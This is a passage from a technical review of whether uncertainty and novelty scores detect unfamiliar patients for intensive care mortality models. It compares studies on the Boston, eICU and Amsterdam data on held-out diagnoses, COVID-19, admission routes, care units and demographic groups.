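The local density is roughly 1 divided by the average distance to the nearest neighbors. A patient at a distance of 4 from neighbors who are 1 apart has an LOF of about 4. If those neighbors are instead 4 apart, the patient's LOF is about 1, which is ordinary. LOF therefore doesn't flag patients merely for having a rare condition if that condition appeared in training.

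Except for LOF, these scores tend to rise for rare patients, whether or not they are new. Meijerink and colleagues point out that extremely sick patients are few and lie in sparse regions of the data, so a high novelty score, like high entropy, can mean that a patient is very ill. Zadorozhny and colleagues therefore recommend checking the scores of patients with the less common outcome separately. Fitting separate models to patients who died and to survivors would not help, because nobody knows which model to use until the outcome is known.

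### Distances inside the prediction model

A neural network passes a patient's record through several layers to produce a list of hidden values, *h*, which the last layer converts to a risk. Researchers can measure how far a new patient's hidden values are from those of the training patients, which requires no second network.

The Mahalanobis score applies the blood test calculation to the hidden values. Researchers compute the average hidden values of the training patients who survived and of those who died, μ₀ and μ₁, and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The score is the squared distance to the nearer average:

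novelty = minimum over c = 0, 1 of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A variant called relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the average of all training patients. This removes variation that all patients share, and it was designed for near-OOD cases. The nearest-neighbor score is the distance from the patient's hidden values to those of the *k*-th closest training patient, and it makes no assumption about how hidden values are distributed.

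A network's hidden values emphasize what mattered for predicting death, so distances between them can be more relevant than distances between raw records. But training may also have removed the features that make a patient unusual. If the network gives body temperature almost no weight, a patient with a highly abnormal temperature has ordinary hidden values and an ordinary score.

Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), one of the six scores in the Amsterdam tests, is designed to prevent this by constraining the network to keep dissimilar records far apart in its hidden values. The score then comes from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose standard deviation grows with distance from known data.

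Azizmalayeri and colleagues also tested signals computed from logits, the network's raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. With two outcomes and one logit for each, the pairs (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give the first outcome a probability of 0.88, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy score, −log(exp z₁ + exp z₂), also depends on their size. It is −2.1 for the first pair and −12.1 for the second, and higher energy is supposed to indicate a less familiar patient. Temperature scaling, another of their 17 signals, divides the logits by a constant. With two outcomes, this doesn't change how patients rank by maximum probability, so scaling cannot improve the detection AUROC of maximum probability.

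### Categories, speed and stored patients

Hospital records mix measurements with categories such as sex or type of surgery. Software usually converts each category to a column of zeros and ones, and most novelty scores then treat that column as a measurement. This exaggerates how unusual patients in rare categories are. If 1% of patients belong to a category, a 1 in that column is almost 10 standard deviations above average after scaling, so one ordinary but uncommon entry can dominate the score.

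Normalizing flows have a more basic problem, because they assume continuous values and a zero-or-one column has no smooth density to learn. Zadorozhny and colleagues suspect that categorical features explain one poor result for their flow, on a version of the data where 84 of the 150 features were categorical. That result came from a group of only four patients, so chance explains it just as well. HI-VAE, a variational autoencoder that Azizmalayeri and colleagues included, gives each column a distribution suited to its type. Predictive uncertainty partly avoids the issue, because training determines how much weight each category gets.

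Speed is not much of an obstacle. In the Amsterdam tests, every novelty score took less than 0.14 seconds per patient to compute. Explaining a score with SHAP took longer, from under two seconds for PPCA and the autoencoder to 68 seconds for LOF.

The need for stored patient data is a bigger obstacle, because a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere may not be allowed to receive that data. LOF needs the training records at prediction time, and the nearest-neighbor score needs every training patient's hidden values. Meijerink and colleagues chose only methods that do not need the training data once the model is built.

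### Models that read the table at prediction time

None of the four hospital studies tested tabular foundation models, which always need a table of examples. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network that its developers train once on millions of artificial datasets, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). A hospital would supply a table of past patients with their outcomes, plus the new patient's record, and TabPFN would return a risk without any retraining. *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models as Surrogates in Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) notes that TabPFN accepts categories and missing values without complex manual preparation. Version 2 supports up to 10,000 examples, fewer than the Boston training set contains, though later versions scale better.

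TabPFN's training aims at a particular average. Let φ stand for a possible rule linking records to outcomes and D for the table of past patients. The risk it returns approximates

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

This resembles an ensemble with infinitely many members, each weighted by how well it fits the table. The range of rules comes from the artificial datasets, so the model's uncertainty depends closely on how its developers designed those datasets, as *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains. Whether the datasets resemble intensive care records is an open question.

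TabPFN also returns only an average risk, which could be about 13% whether the table held 1,000 similar patients or 15. An ensemble provides separate risks that can be used to compute the spread or mutual information. Researchers are working on this limitation of TabPFN. *TabMGP* (2025) derives uncertainty about a quantity of interest by querying TabPFN's predictions, and *TabCUQ* (2026) addresses the uncertainty caused by a limited table.

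The older signals can also be applied to these models. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) computes 15 of them, including entropy, energy, Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbors, on recent versions of TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL. Its 14 datasets include heart disease and readmission of diabetes patients, but no intensive care records.

In-context density estimation does for novelty scores what TabPFN does for predictions. Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, trained a network called ICED on artificial datasets for which they knew the exact density at every point. Given a new table D, without outcomes, and a record *q*, ICED returns

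f(q | D) ≈ log p(q) + c_D

and −f is the novelty score. The constant c_D is unknown but is the same for every patient compared with the same table, so it does not affect detection AUROC. It does mean that a threshold chosen for one hospital's table may not carry over to another's, or even to the same hospital's table after an update.

On ADBench, a general collection of datasets for detecting anomalies, ICED had an average AUROC of 0.883, third among 26 methods and within a point of the best. That is impressive for a model that needs no fitting, but its training data differed from hospital data in two ways. It was trained on artificial tables with 2 to 50 features and 200 to 2,000 rows, whereas the Boston data have hundreds of features and thousands of stays. The categorical columns in those tables were also statistically independent of all other columns. In a hospital, being on a ventilator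 goes with particular oxygen and breathing values, and a mismatch could be what makes a patient unusual. ICED's training data had no such links, so someone should test it on held-out patients before relying on it.

The table compares what the main signals require.

| Signal | Needed at prediction time | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability, entropy | The prediction model | As in the prediction model |
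| Spread, mutual information | Several models, or many passes through one | As in the prediction model |
| PPCA | Averages and factor weights | Read as measurements |
| Autoencoder | A second network | Read as measurements; HI-VAE models each type separately |
| Normalizing flow | A second network | Poorly suited |
| LOF | All training records | Depends on how distance is defined |
| Mahalanobis | Two averages and a covariance matrix | As in the prediction model |
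| Nearest neighbors | Hidden values of all training patients | As in the prediction model |
| TabPFN | A table of past patients with outcomes | Accepted directly |
| ICED | A table of past patients | Accepted, but trained only on independent ones |

### The uncertainty that statisticians want reported

Riley and colleagues ask developers to report a narrower kind of uncertainty: how much a patient's estimated risk would change if the developers had drawn a different sample of the same size from the same population. One way to measure this is to refit the model on many bootstrap resamples and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the patient's estimated risks.

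One example is a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, built once from 40,830 patients and once from a random 500 of them, with 10,000 bootstrap refits each time. For one person, the small-sample model estimated a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58. The interval was wide because 500 patients, only 35 of whom died, are too few to estimate the model precisely, not because the person was unfamiliar in any sense.

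The calculation is nearly the same as for a bootstrapped ensemble, with thousands of refits instead of five. But Riley and colleagues warn that the uncertainty estimates may be unreliable unless the data represent the people on whom the model will be used. A held-out group test deliberately breaks that condition. If a model trained without epilepsy patients gives one of them a narrow interval, it means that resampling the other patients barely changes the estimate, which could still be badly wrong.

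## Does uncertainty rise for a diagnosis missing from training?

Uncertainty mostly does not rise for a diagnosis missing from training. Meijerink and colleagues held out five diagnoses from the Boston data, one at a time, and their ensembles and dropout network detected each one with an AUROC close to 0.5. Their variational autoencoder, which gives a novelty score, stayed slightly above 0.5. It clearly beat the other methods on other kinds of held-out group, but all the methods performed about the same on diagnoses. Meijerink and colleagues suggest that unforeseen diseases may be an especially hard problem for models that use tabular records.

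Ulmer and colleagues then tested four of the five diagnoses with more signals and a second database. None of the signals, including the two novelty scores, reliably detected any of the four diagnoses in either database. The table describes the groups, and its last column gives the prediction AUROC on the held-out patients, excluding the badly fitted Bayes-by-Backprop network.

| Held-out diagnosis | Share of cohort, Boston / eICU | Features that differ, Boston / eICU | Prediction AUROC, Boston / eICU |
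|---|---|---|---|
| Acute or unspecified kidney failure | 20.2% / 14.3% | 57% / 75% | 0.77–0.78 / 0.78–0.80 |
| Epilepsy, convulsions | 4.6% / 4.6% | 40% / 60% | about 0.82 / about 0.82 |
| Hypertension with complications | 10.8% / 1.2% | 51% / 39% | 0.80–0.81 / 0.87–0.91 |
| Thyroid disorders | 8.2% / 2.8% | 39% / 39% | 0.81 / 0.84–0.85 |

### Does the missing warning matter?

A standard network in the same study had a prediction AUROC of about 0.85 on ordinary patients in Boston and 0.84 on those in eICU. Its AUROC on most of the held-out groups was within a few hundredths of that. For eICU patients with complicated hypertension, it was higher than for ordinary patients, although the network had trained on nobody with that code. A warning would have been a false alarm for groups like this.

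Kidney failure is the exception. The AUROC drops by about 0.07 in Boston and 0.05 in eICU, and no signal indicates this. Patients with kidney failure may be harder to rank, even for a model trained on them. To check, researchers would have to train a second model with kidney failure patients included and test it on other patients with the same diagnosis. If that model also had an AUROC of 0.78, the missing training data would not explain the drop.

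A model can also have a good prediction AUROC and still make a serious error, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. In the Boston cohort, 21.7% of the patients with kidney failure died. Meijerink and colleagues' counts imply a death rate of about 11% among the other patients. A model trained only on those other patients might rank the kidney failure patients correctly but underestimate all their risks, if its inputs don't capture how much sicker they are. Its AUROC on the kidney failure patients would be the same as if the risks were right.

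The high death rate also makes kidney failure a poor test of uncertainty, because entropy tends to be higher for sicker patients whether or not their diagnosis was in the training data. Thyroid disorders are a fairer test in this respect, since 13.5% of those patients died, compared with 13.2% of the whole cohort.

### How a group can differ on 75% of features and go undetected

Newborns were the only Boston group the models detected, and they differed from the training patients on 70% of features. Kidney failure patients in eICU differed on 75%, but the models did not detect them. The share of features that differ therefore does not by itself determine whether the models detect a group.

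The size of the group is part of the answer. With about 5,400 kidney failure patients in the eICU cohort, a difference of roughly 0.04 standard deviations is enough to reach p < 0.01. A feature that differs by so little is almost useless for telling individual patients apart, since on its own it would give a detection AUROC of about 0.51. Some of the differences are surely larger, but the percentage doesn't show how many.

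The features also overlap, because each of the 14 measurements supplies 42 of them. If kidney failure patients breathe slightly faster, that one small difference can appear in dozens of features, such as the average breathing rate over the whole 48 hours, the average over the first half, and the maximum over the last quarter.

### What two days of measurements reveal about a diagnosis

The 14 measurements are three blood pressures, four scores from a coma scale, heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood oxygen, inhaled oxygen concentration, blood sugar and blood acidity. Doctors diagnose acute kidney failure from creatinine and urine output, and neither is on the list. Blood acidity comes closest to indicating kidney failure, because failing kidneys clear acid poorly, but sepsis and many other conditions also make the blood more acidic.

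The other diagnoses are also hard to identify from the 14 measurements. Doctors diagnose thyroid disorders from hormone levels, and if tablets keep those levels normal, the measurements may show no sign of the disorder. A seizure lowers the coma score, but so do sedation, strokes and head injuries, all common in intensive care. Blood pressure is one of the measurements, but intensive care staff treat high blood pressure, so the readings partly reflect the drugs.

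Secondary diagnoses blur the groups further by bringing in patients whose main illness is one the model was trained on, like the thyroid patient with pneumonia. Other patients have a condition but no code for it, so they are wrongly left out of its group. Patients coded with complicated hypertension make up 10.8% of the Boston cohort but only 1.2% of the eICU cohort. Differences in how hospitals record diagnoses are more likely to explain this ninefold gap than a real difference between two sets of US intensive care patients. If so, many eICU patients with complicated hypertension have no code for it and stay in the training data, so the model is still trained on patients with the condition. That could also help explain why it predicts so well for the patients who do have the code.

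A better test would hold out from training everyone whose main reason for admission was a particular disease. The held-out group would then exclude patients for whom the diagnosis is incidental, and the test would be closer to what happens when a hospital suddenly receives patients with a new disease.

If the model's inputs included the diagnosis, an uncertainty signal would be largely unnecessary, because software could check whether the diagnosis code had occurred in training and display a warning if it hadn't. The signals in these tests would be useful where that check fails, for instance when doctors haven't reached a diagnosis yet or when a new disease doesn't have a code.

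### COVID-19 in Amsterdam

The results were much better for COVID-19, a disease that really was new. Zadorozhny and colleagues compared the novelty scores of the Amsterdam unit's 130 confirmed and 140 suspected COVID-19 patients with those of its ordinary records. For the confirmed patients, the autoencoder, the variational autoencoder and PPCA all had a detection AUROC above 0.70. The normalizing flow scored above 0.90 for both confirmed and suspected patients. The study left out predictive uncertainty, so we don't know whether a model's risk estimates would have been less certain for these patients.

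Better scoring methods can't be the whole explanation, because Ulmer and colleagues also used an autoencoder and PPCA, of similar size, and both failed on all four diagnoses. The flow might be an improvement, but neither of the studies that withheld old diagnoses tried a flow.

The inputs were more informative in Amsterdam. The 56 features include creatinine, urea, white blood cells, C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), and the ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen breathed in. Severe COVID-19 affects several of these. COVID-19 was also usually the reason these patients were in intensive care, whereas a thyroid disorder seldom is. Both are good reasons to expect a disease like COVID-19 to be easier to detect than a diagnosis coded at the end of a hospital stay.

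But the COVID-19 patients differed from the ordinary ones in other ways that could have raised their scores, perhaps most importantly in ventilation. The study's entry rules excluded patients on a ventilator, so the ordinary records contain none. The COVID-19 records came from a national collection that Fleuren, Dam and colleagues (2021) describe in *The Dutch Data Warehouse, a multicenter and full-admission electronic health records database*. Across that collection, 75.6% of patients needed a breathing tube at some point. The share may have been different among the Amsterdam patients on the days in question, but it was probably substantial. The flow was also the best of the six scores at separating ventilated patients from ordinary ones, so it could have flagged many COVID-19 patients just for being on a ventilator. It might have done the same for ventilated patients with ordinary pneumonia.

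The patients also came from a later period. The national collection covers admissions from February 2020 to March 2021, while the public version of the Amsterdam database available at the time covered 2003 to 2016. If the ordinary records come from those years, at least three years of changes in equipment and treatment separate the two groups. The pandemic also changed which patients were admitted. Fleuren and colleagues note that units were at times completely full, so some patients who would normally have been admitted may be missing.

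Finally, the COVID-19 data went through a different process. Staff on the national project matched each hospital's measurements by hand to a common vocabulary, converted units, and combined related measurements. For example, they combined bladder and esophageal temperatures into a single temperature, although the collection also keeps the detailed version. The Amsterdam features include separate blood and internal temperatures. A small mismatch in a conversion like this would affect every COVID-19 record and none of the ordinary ones, and a flow is the kind of method that could detect it.

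Fleuren and colleagues included patients without a positive test if a score of clinical suspicion was compatible with COVID-19. Some of them may have had something else, yet the flow scored above 0.90 for the suspected group. This hints that it may have responded to things the suspected and confirmed patients shared, such as severe lung failure, the time period or the data processing. The evidence is weak, though, because most of the suspected patients may well have had the disease.

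Researchers could separate these explanations by holding out patients with severe influenza from the older Amsterdam records, which would test a comparable lung disease without the change of period or data processing. They could also score patients admitted in 2020 for unrelated reasons, after putting their records through the national process. If those patients scored as high as the COVID-19 patients, that would mean the flow had not detected the disease itself. Without such tests, an AUROC of 0.90 shows that the flow would have flagged the COVID-19 patients, but not that it would flag patients with the next new disease.

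### Unseen diseases in medical images

Medical images allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can sometimes change the disease while keeping the equipment the same. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 signals on three collections of medical images, two of which include diseases missing from training.

In one of them, a network learned to distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of people with normal cognition. Gutbrod and colleagues then gave it scans of people with stroke damage or gliomas, a type of brain tumor. They also left all scans made on one scanner model out of training, to test the network on unfamiliar equipment with familiar conditions. The table gives the detection AUROC for five of the signals. ViM combines the network's hidden values with its raw outputs.

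| Signal | Stroke | Glioma | New scanner, same conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Dropout | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| ViM | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two signals based on predicted probabilities did no better than the hospital models. Although the gliomas in these scans affect large parts of the brain, the network's confidence was no lower for them than for ordinary scans.

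The other three signals score very well on the stroke and glioma scans, but they react about as strongly to a new scanner as to a brain tumor (last column). The stroke and glioma scans came from other collections, so they probably differed in equipment as well as disease, and these figures don't show which difference the signals detected. The Amsterdam test has the same weakness.

The second collection avoids this problem. A network learned to recognize dividing cells in microscope images of breast cancer, and Gutbrod and colleagues tested it on other tumors. For two of these, the images came from the same institution, scanner and staining as the breast cancer images. The best signal overall, Mahalanobis distance across several layers, had a detection AUROC of 0.72 for one and 0.74 for the other. ViM, the second-best signal overall, scored only 0.62 and 0.51 on the same two tumors. For tumors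 where the scanner or staining had also changed, Mahalanobis distance scored about 0.99. It scored just as high for breast cancer images from a different scanner, which showed no new disease.

Those two tumors are the closest match to a diagnosis held out from a single hospital's records. An image shows the diseased tissue itself, while 14 bedside measurements show only some of a disease's effects on the body. If a new tumor is this hard to detect even in images of it, it isn't surprising that a thyroid disorder is hard to detect from heart rate and blood pressure.

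Even 0.72 is probably too optimistic for a disease that nobody has anticipated. The method behind this result uses a validation set of familiar and unfamiliar images to learn how much weight to give each layer of the network. Gutbrod and colleagues took the unfamiliar images from the same collections as the test images, though they kept the two sets separate. A hospital facing a new disease would have no such examples until the first patients arrived.

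## Does uncertainty rise when patients arrive by a different route?

Intensive care units admit some patients after planned operations and others as emergencies. If a hospital trains a model on one group and uses it on the other, the new patients differ from the training patients in how they arrived, whatever their diagnosis. Meijerink et al. and Ulmer et al. both tested whether uncertainty rises for such patients, using the same Boston cohort, and reached opposite conclusions about emergency patients.

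### Two readings of the emergency test

Both teams trained models on planned admissions only and ran them on the 18,299 emergency and urgent ones. Meijerink and colleagues found that their ensembles and dropout network were more uncertain about the emergency patients than about ordinary test patients. Of the 13 groups they held out, these methods detected this one most clearly. The models also predicted deaths relatively poorly for emergency patients, so uncertainty seemed to be higher where predictions were worse. The team saw the same pattern in most other groups. But detection AUROC was close to 0.5 for every group except emergency and planned admissions, so the pattern depends heavily on those two.

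Ulmer and colleagues found that the uncertainty signals were barely better than guessing at detecting emergency patients. The prediction AUROC for these patients was 0.71 to 0.75 (excluding the badly fitted Bayes-by-Backprop network), compared with about 0.85 for networks trained and tested on the whole cohort. Ulmer and colleagues conclude that such models "would confidently give poor predictions", and that a hospital would notice only after treating several of these patients.

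So the two teams agree that predictions get worse but disagree about whether uncertainty rises. Emergency patients may be harder to rank, but leaving them out of training also lowers the AUROC. They account for about 97% of the deaths in the cohort and 85% of the survivors, so about 82% of the pairs of one death and one survivor used to calculate the overall AUROC consist of two emergency patients. To reach the overall AUROC of 0.85, a network trained on emergency patients must score at least about 0.81 on them, even if it ranks all the other pairs correctly. A network that hasn't trained on them scores about 0.74.

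It is less clear that unfamiliarity caused the drop, because a model trained only on planned admissions has about 2,000 stays to learn from, with fewer than 70 deaths. In the eICU cohort, where holding out the emergency group removes less than 3% of the data, the prediction AUROC was about 0.82 for that group and 0.84 for ordinary patients. This suggests that the small training set caused much of the drop in Boston, although hospitals in the two databases may define "emergency" differently.

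### What could explain the disagreement

The two studies used the same patients and the same outcome, and both tested entropy as a signal. They differed in how they built their models:

| | Meijerink and colleagues | Ulmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical variables | 17 | 14 |
| Features | 714 | 588 |
| Hidden layers of each network in the ensemble | Two, with 100 units each | One, with 30 units |
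| Dropout during training | 50% | About 16% |
| Extra weight on deaths | Yes | None mentioned |
| Limit on training | Stops after two rounds without improvement | Stops after three, or after ten rounds in total |

Neither team ran the emergency test with the other's settings, so what follows is conjecture.

The extra weight on deaths is the most likely cause. Only 3.4% of planned patients die, so a model trained on them with balanced weights counts each death about 28 times. Entropy then peaks at a risk of 3.4% instead of 50%, and falls to about 0.4 bits at risks of 0.3% and 30%. Many emergency patients are only moderately ill and could be close to the peak, while many planned patients have a tiny risk and would have much lower entropy. In that case the emergency group would look more uncertain because of its risk levels rather than because its patients were unlike those in the training data.

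Without weights, a model that estimated both groups' risks correctly should also be more uncertain about emergency patients. Their average risk of 14.8% gives an entropy of 0.60 bits, compared with 0.21 bits for planned patients at 3.4%. Ulmer and colleagues found almost no difference in uncertainty between the groups. One possible reason is that their models gave many emergency patients the low risks typical of planned ones. If so, the models underestimated emergency patients' risk as well as ranking patients badly, but checking this would require the predicted risks.

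Network size could matter too. The networks in the first study have about 82,000 weights each, and those in the second have about 18,000. With fewer than 70 deaths in the training data, the predictions of larger networks can differ more from one another, which moves their average toward 0.5. However, Meijerink and colleagues also tested a bootstrapped logistic regression with only 715 weights, and they describe the same pattern for their methods as a group.

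Another possible explanation is that the networks of Ulmer and colleagues may have stopped training too early. They were allowed at most ten passes through the data, which on 2,000 stays gives a network about a seventh as many adjustments as it would get on the full cohort. The three missing variables seem the least likely explanation, because emergency patients still differed from planned ones on 59% of the remaining features.

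Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a similar test on newer records from the same hospital. They treated patients admitted for surgery on the same day as familiar and everyone else as unfamiliar. The maximum predicted probability detected unfamiliar patients with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.63 across three networks, which is better than guessing but by too little to be useful. When set to flag 95% of the unfamiliar patients, almost every signal they tried also flagged about 90% or more of the familiar ones.

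This result is closer to the pessimistic reading, which is the safer one for a hospital to assume for now. Both earlier teams published their code, so somebody could settle the question fairly easily by training the same networks with and without the extra weight on deaths.

### Planned patients

When the planned admissions are held out instead, the model has plenty of emergency patients to train on. The two teams agree on this case. Meijerink and colleagues found that their ensembles were more certain about the unseen planned patients than about the emergency patients they had trained on. Ulmer and colleagues mention planned patients as an example of a group on which predictive uncertainty fails far worse than novelty scores.

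Yet the models predicted well for planned patients. In the tests by Ulmer and colleagues, the prediction AUROC for this group was between 0.86 and 0.88, again leaving out Bayes-by-Backprop. That is slightly above the 0.85 for ordinary patients, but the group has only about 97 deaths, so the margin of error is roughly 0.04 either way. It is safest to conclude that the models ranked planned patients about as well as ordinary ones.

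The low uncertainty is also understandable, since patients with planned admissions rarely die and a prediction of low risk counts as certain. The model's confidence was mostly justified even though these patients were unfamiliar, so a detection AUROC below 0.5 is not necessarily a failure here. A later section discusses whether such a group needs a warning.

The eICU results are more worrying. Planned patients there differ from the rest on 81% of features, more than any other group in either database, yet no signal detected them reliably. One network's predictions were somewhat worse for them, without a warning: its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for ordinary patients. The comparison with Boston is loose, though, because the emergency and planned groups together make up only a fifth of the eICU cohort. Most of the training patients therefore carry neither label, and some of them may also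 have come for planned care.

Ulmer and colleagues also plotted the eICU patients in two dimensions, using a method that places patients with similar records close together. The planned patients were scattered among the others. Their averages differ on most features, but a planned patient usually has close neighbors who arrived some other way.

The variational autoencoder detected admission type better than the ensembles did. Meijerink and colleagues report that its novelty score was above 0.5 for both emergency and planned patients. However, it would also have flagged planned patients for whom the prediction model worked well.

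### The unit that admits them first

Large hospitals have several intensive care units, and a model built in one may later be used in another. Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested this situation by training on patients first admitted to the Boston hospital's cardiovascular unit and treating patients from all its other units as unfamiliar. The table gives the detection AUROC for some of their signals in this test and in the admission-type test.

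| Signal | First care unit | Admission type |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| PPCA | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Normalizing flow | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Maximum probability, plain network | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbors, plain network | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Maximum probability, transformer | 0.78 | 0.63 |

The care unit is easier to detect than the admission type, probably because it gives more information about the patient. Many people in a cardiovascular unit are recovering from heart surgery, and their first two days follow a fairly regular course. Patients not admitted for same-day surgery can be in intensive care for almost any other reason.

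On the plain network, most signals based on its output had an AUROC of about 0.66, whether they used the maximum probability, the energy score or rescaled probabilities. Switching to a transformer, a network that learns which features to consider together, raised most of these AUROCs to about 0.78, so the choice of network mattered more than the choice among these signals. These results don't prove that the networks responded to unfamiliarity, because if patients in the other units were sicker, their predictions would tend to have higher entropy anyway. Azizmalayeri and colleagues did not run the test in the other direction.

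Their list of inputs for the Boston data includes both admission type and first care unit, which creates another possible shortcut. They presumably removed whichever one defined the groups, since otherwise the novelty scores should have been nearly perfect. But if admission type stayed in during the care unit test, it could have revealed which group many patients belonged to, because heart surgery patients are often admitted on the day of their operation.

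Even with an AUROC of 0.79, the autoencoder had to flag about 73% of the cardiovascular patients in order to flag 95% of the patients from other units.

The flow's 0.32 is far enough below 0.5 to be a serious failure. It consistently rated patients from unfamiliar units as more typical than new patients from the unit it had trained on, across five runs. A flow can do this if the training patients vary widely and the unfamiliar ones fall near the middle of their range. That explanation is a guess here, and it doesn't account for why the autoencoder scored the same patients correctly. The best method in Amsterdam was the worst in this test, so results from one database aren't enough for a hospital to choose a novelty score.

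*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) held out each of the Boston hospital's six largest care units in turn, using 58,879 patients, and trained models to predict death in hospital from the first day's data. Each patient gets a set of possible outcomes (survival, death, both or neither) instead of an uncertainty score. This method, called conformal prediction, uses patients with known outcomes to choose a threshold at which the sets should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The guarantee assumes that new patients resemble those used to choose the threshold, which may not be true of patients from a new unit.

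You and colleagues divided the patients in each held-out unit by whether staff had recorded a particular measurement, and checked whether the 90% figure held in each group. With a single threshold for everyone, the figure was off in the worse group by an average of 8.3 percentage points for logistic regression, 6.0 for boosted decision trees and 5.8 for a small neural network. Choosing a separate threshold for each group reduced these errors to 5.2, 4.1 and 2.9 points. The errors can go in either direction, so they show that the models' uncertainty was less accurate than stated, but not that the models were overconfident in a new unit.

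The errors were smaller, about 3 to 4 points with a single threshold, when You and colleagues tested across hospitals in eICU. But each eICU test pools many hospitals, so errors in opposite directions at different hospitals can cancel out, which cannot happen in a test on a single care unit. The smaller errors therefore don't show that hospitals differ less than units within one hospital do.

Good overall accuracy can also hide failures on the patients who die. In one eICU test, the prediction sets contained the true outcome for 89.5% of all patients, but they included death for only 16.1% of those who died. Setting thresholds by both risk and outcome raised the figure for patients who died to about 91% in both databases. However, more than 60% of patients then got a set containing both survival and death, which doesn't help a doctor predict which will happen.

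### Treatment and days before discharge

The results from Amsterdam are much better. Zadorozhny and colleagues tested novelty scores rather than predictive uncertainty, using patients whose condition or treatment put them outside the model's intended use.

In the timing test, five of the six novelty scores, all but DUE, rose steadily with the number of days left before discharge. The flow separated the groups almost perfectly once patients were four or five days from discharge.

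For the treatment tests, the familiar records came from any day of an eligible patient's stay, not just the last. Some of those patients were still quite ill, which made the groups harder to separate. Most scores were nevertheless higher for patients on a ventilator and for those on continuous blood filtration. The flow again separated the groups best, with a detection AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 for patients receiving norepinephrine, which raises dangerously low blood pressure, or enoximone, which strengthens the heartbeat. The norepinephrine group had 774 patients and the enoximone group only 57.

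The last test grouped patients by where they went when they left the unit. Most scores were better at detecting patients who had died than patients transferred to another hospital. Zadorozhny and colleagues find this reassuring, since transferred patients should look more like those ready for discharge. This result is expected, but it is weak evidence because only ten of the patients in this test had died, while 701 had been transferred.

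### Why stage of illness is easier to detect than route

A patient on norepinephrine is in many ways a more extreme case than one who arrived as an emergency. Doctors start the drug based on monitor readings and blood tests, and many of the same measurements are inputs to the novelty score. The Amsterdam features include blood pressure, lactate (which often rises when circulation fails) and whether staff measured cardiac output at all. Staff usually measure cardiac output only when they are worried about a patient's circulation, so knowing whether they measured it may be quite informative. Creatinine, urea and urine output are similarly informative about patients who need blood filtration.

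The inputs mostly leave out what determines admission type, such as whether a surgeon scheduled the operation in advance. Two patients may have the same heart rate, blood pressure and temperature after bowel surgery, even if one waited a month for the operation and the other came in that night with a perforation. Emergency patients are sicker on average, and their average measurements differ as a result, but not reliably enough to tell individual patients apart.

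The training groups also differ. In the timing test, they were people well enough to leave intensive care, who are fairly alike, so a seriously ill patient stands out. The Boston and eICU models trained on the first 48 hours of intensive care, when patients range from comfortable to dying, so nearly any new patient closely resembles someone in the training group. Those tests also compare everyone over the same 48 hours, which removes the timing differences that made the Amsterdam groups so easy to separate.

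Changes in treatment can also make predictions less accurate. In *Sign-Constrained Intervention Effects for Domain-Generalizable ICU World Models*, Xu, Konz and colleagues (2026) used records from three intensive care databases to test models that forecast a patient's vital signs under a given course of treatment. Every model that learned only from data lost more accuracy when the intensity of treatment changed than when the patient population did. Xu and colleagues attribute this to doctors raising doses as patients get worse. A model can therefore learn to associate a drug that raises blood pressure with falling pressure, and this link holds only while doctors' dosing habits stay the same. The study measured errors in forecasting vital signs, and models that predict death might behave differently.

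If the same is true of models that predict death, a change in dosing habits could be both dangerous and hard to detect. If a hospital began giving norepinephrine earlier, to patients who were less ill, the drug would keep their blood pressure near normal. The Amsterdam inputs do not include drug doses, so these patients' records could look ordinary even though the same readings now meant something different. The flow's score of 0.97 may not apply to them, because it was measured on people who received the drug under the old habits.

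## Does uncertainty rise for demographic groups missing from training?

Hospitals usually record a patient's sex and age on admission, so software could check directly whether the training data included similar people. Researchers still leave these groups out of training to learn whether uncertainty would rise for a missing population that nobody had thought to check for. Uncertainty doesn't rise when one sex is left out, and it hardly rises when an ethnic group is. When an age group is left out, the result depends on which outcome the model predicts. Newborns are the only demographic group that Ulmer and colleagues' signals detected.

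### Sex

Ulmer and colleagues held out women and then men. The sexes differed on about 30% of features in Boston and 50% in eICU, but no signal separated the held-out sex from ordinary patients in either database. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained on women, treated men as unfamiliar, and tested all 58 combinations of signal and network. The detection AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.52 in MIMIC-IV and from 0.43 to 0.55 in eICU. Even 0.55 is too low to be useful, and nobody could have known in advance which combination would reach it.

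Meijerink and colleagues had more success with their variational autoencoder, which clearly beat their ensembles on both sex and ethnicity. This may be because their variables include height and weight, which Ulmer and colleagues left out, and each supplies 42 features. Men are taller than women on average, so an autoencoder trained on one sex could reconstruct the other sex's height poorly in many columns at once. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also had height and weight for eICU, but only as two columns among about 590, and their variational autoencoder scored 0.51. This explanation is conjecture, but removing height and weight from the Boston data would be an easy way to test it.

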